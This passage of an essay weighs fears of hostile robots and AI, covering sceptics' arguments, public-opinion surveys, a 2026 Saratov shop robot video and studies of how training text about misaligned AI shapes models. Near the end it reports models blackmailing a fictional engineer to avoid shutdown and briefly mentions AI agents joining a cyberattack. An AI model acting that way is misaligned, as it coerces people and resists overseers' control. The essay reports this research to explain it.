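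Ng's objection, that worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, has held up the worst. Russell answered that a better comparison is moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what people will breathe there. Since then, hundreds of AI agents have joined an attack on a company's computers, which no system could have done in 2015. The objection is still reasonable for a fleet of scheming humanoid robots, because those don't exist.

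LeCun's argument answers the fear of resentful robots like those in *R.U.R.*, but not the concern raised by Russell's coffee robot. Brooks is also right to warn against judging a machine by one performance, but his warning applies to safety too, since a robot that behaves well in a demonstration may not do so elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is the hardest to answer, because it predicts much of what has happened to robots so far. Regulators grounded the MAX and stopped new robotaxi permits after Wuhan, and buyers keep most humanoids away from the public. But the MAX had passed certification before its fatal crashes, so the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on sometimes comes after people have died. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they thought needed separate analysis. That is a large gap, since armies have the most dangerous machines and strong reasons to hurry.

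### Effects on the public and on policy

Sceptics also blame films for frightening people into bad policy. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre wondering whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. There is little evidence that films have such a strong effect.

Stephen Cave and colleagues at Cambridge surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and reported in 2019 that 25% thought AI meant robots, while 42% could give a plausible definition of it. Most of the common ideas about AI's future made respondents more worried than excited. But a survey like this can't separate the influence of films from that of news reports or people's own jobs.

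The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found that about 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 26% supported them. Support for a campaign to ban them was no different when the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of a neutral description. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it", although the name did seem to affect media coverage. If half the sample saw each wording, the survey could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points, so it rules out only a large effect.

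Carpenter and Kevin Young later ran a survey experiment on science fiction, described on the political science site Good Authority. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have caused this, or people who already distrusted such machines may have been more interested in the films. Context can also matter. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons when they learned the weapons would protect American troops.

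Some fiction makes people more comfortable with robots. Psychologists in Germany showed one group a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and another group a film without one. The first group afterward had a clearer understanding of what humanoids are, and this understanding was linked to a stronger sense of connection with them.

At least one film plainly influenced policy. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his generals whether this could happen, and they told him the problem was worse than he thought. Fifteen months later he signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film probably helped because its break-in was realistic, even though its talking computer was not. It would have been much less useful if it had led officials to look for resentful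 machines.

### The robot in the Saratov shop

In September 2026 a security-camera video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, gave millions of people a chance to judge a robot by its movements. Guevara (2026), in *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed*, reports more than nine million views on Instagram by 2 September. A customer offers his hand to Syoma, a humanoid that gives technical advice, and shoves it when it doesn't respond. The robot takes what looks like a kung fu stance, then kicks and punches in his direction while two employees try to hold it back. According to Charter 97's *Видеохит: в России робот вступил в драку с покупателем магазина* (2026), an employee ended the fight by pressing the power button on the robot's back. Nobody seems to have been hurt.

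Many viewers saw this as revenge. The Greek site Newsbeast quotes one who thought humans were finished and another who wrote that *The Terminator* had warned us. A third made the better point that robots don't adopt martial-arts poses unless somebody has programmed them to.

Balance control could explain the first moments after the shove. To avoid falling, a robot has to put a foot roughly where its body is heading. Engineers estimate the length of this step as

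step = v × √(h / g)

where v is the speed the push gives the body, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. One viewer put Syoma's height at four feet, so h might be 0.65 metres. A shove that moved the body at half a metre a second would then require a step of about 13 cm, away from the customer. The robot would also have to act fast. If it did nothing, its lean would double about every fifth of a second, so a successful recovery takes a second or so.

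That explanation fits a stagger and some arm-waving. It fits the rest poorly, because the robot advanced on the man, and Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) reports that the attack began a few seconds after the push. Unstable feedback can keep a robot thrashing, but it wouldn't normally produce a recognisable fighting stance. A stored routine is more likely, since several makers have shown humanoids performing martial arts. The push might have triggered the routine by mistake, or somebody might have started it by remote control.

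Staging would explain the video at least as well as a fault would. The shop published the footage itself, and O São Gonçalo's *Robô entra em ‘modo combate’ e ataca cliente em loja na Rússia* notes that the shop had introduced Syoma on social media only days before. In its statement, the shop joked about an "emotional restart" and perhaps a new iPhone for the customer. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* adds that the shop often uses the robot in comic videos, including a series in which it goes on dates. iXBT.com's *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* (2026) reports that viewers noticed a woman behind the counter hardly reacted.

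None of this proves that the fight was staged. Even the date is uncertain. The shop's post of 2 September dated the event to 1 September, while Novinky's *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil* puts it at the end of August. A log of the robot's commands would probably show whether someone had selected a fighting routine, but nobody has published one. If the shop did stage the fight, the robot was helping its operator advertise the shop.

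An uprising is the least supported explanation for the video, but dismissing it as a joke would be a mistake. A robot that kicks on cue is dangerous to anyone standing too close, whatever started the routine. Monitor describes a show in Urumqi, China, a few weeks earlier, in which a robot performing a roundhouse kick accidentally hit a child in the stomach.

### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text that includes stories about hostile AI and essays warning against it. If a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, the stories could contribute to the kind of hostile behavior they describe.

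Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch on different collections of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes it small by current standards. The researchers added documents about misaligned AI to one collection and documents about well-behaved AI to another, in each case about 1% of the text. The documents ranged from research papers and news articles to science fiction. A further collection left out most material about AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful choice. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the questions:

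| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The hostile text made the model somewhat worse on familiar situations and no worse on new ones. Random guessing between two choices would produce the harmful one 50% of the time, so 51% shows no real preference for harm. The 9% rate does show a clear preference for the acceptable choice.

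After further training, of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model with the extra hostile text now made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But hostile text added only near the end of the original training did have a lasting bad effect. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, and they tested the models on choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting in the world.

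The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, since most of the added documents weren't stories. When the researchers tried stories alone, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, the results were much worse than with documents about specific dangerous situations. They suspect that plots and scenery take up too much of the text.

Anthropic's own tests led it to a more favourable view of stories. In 2025 the company reported that its Claude models, and those of other developers, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in science fiction often do. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name, which is consistent with it playing a different character.

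The researchers then trained models on about 12,000 new stories in which AIs acted well and explained their reasons. Adding these stories to other training documents cut bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In one experiment, stories combined with documents about Claude's written principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answer.

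These results come from Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. They show that good stories can help, but they don't establish whether hostile ones caused the problem. To test that, Anthropic would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the hostile fiction. Kutasov and colleagues also found that other kinds of training text can help. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced the bad behaviour about as much as training on a set of practice dilemmas 28 times as large.

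The Next Web (2026) describes the explanation as reassuring, because a model that copies a pattern from old stories is less mysterious than one with goals of its own. It is also easier to correct, if developers can find the pattern. But a robot whose planner had copied the same pattern could endanger people nearby whether or not it had goals of its own. Robot planners often use language models trained on web text, so they may have learned from the same stories. Neither team tested a robot, and it is unknown whether a habit learned from fiction would survive the robot's later training and affect its movements.
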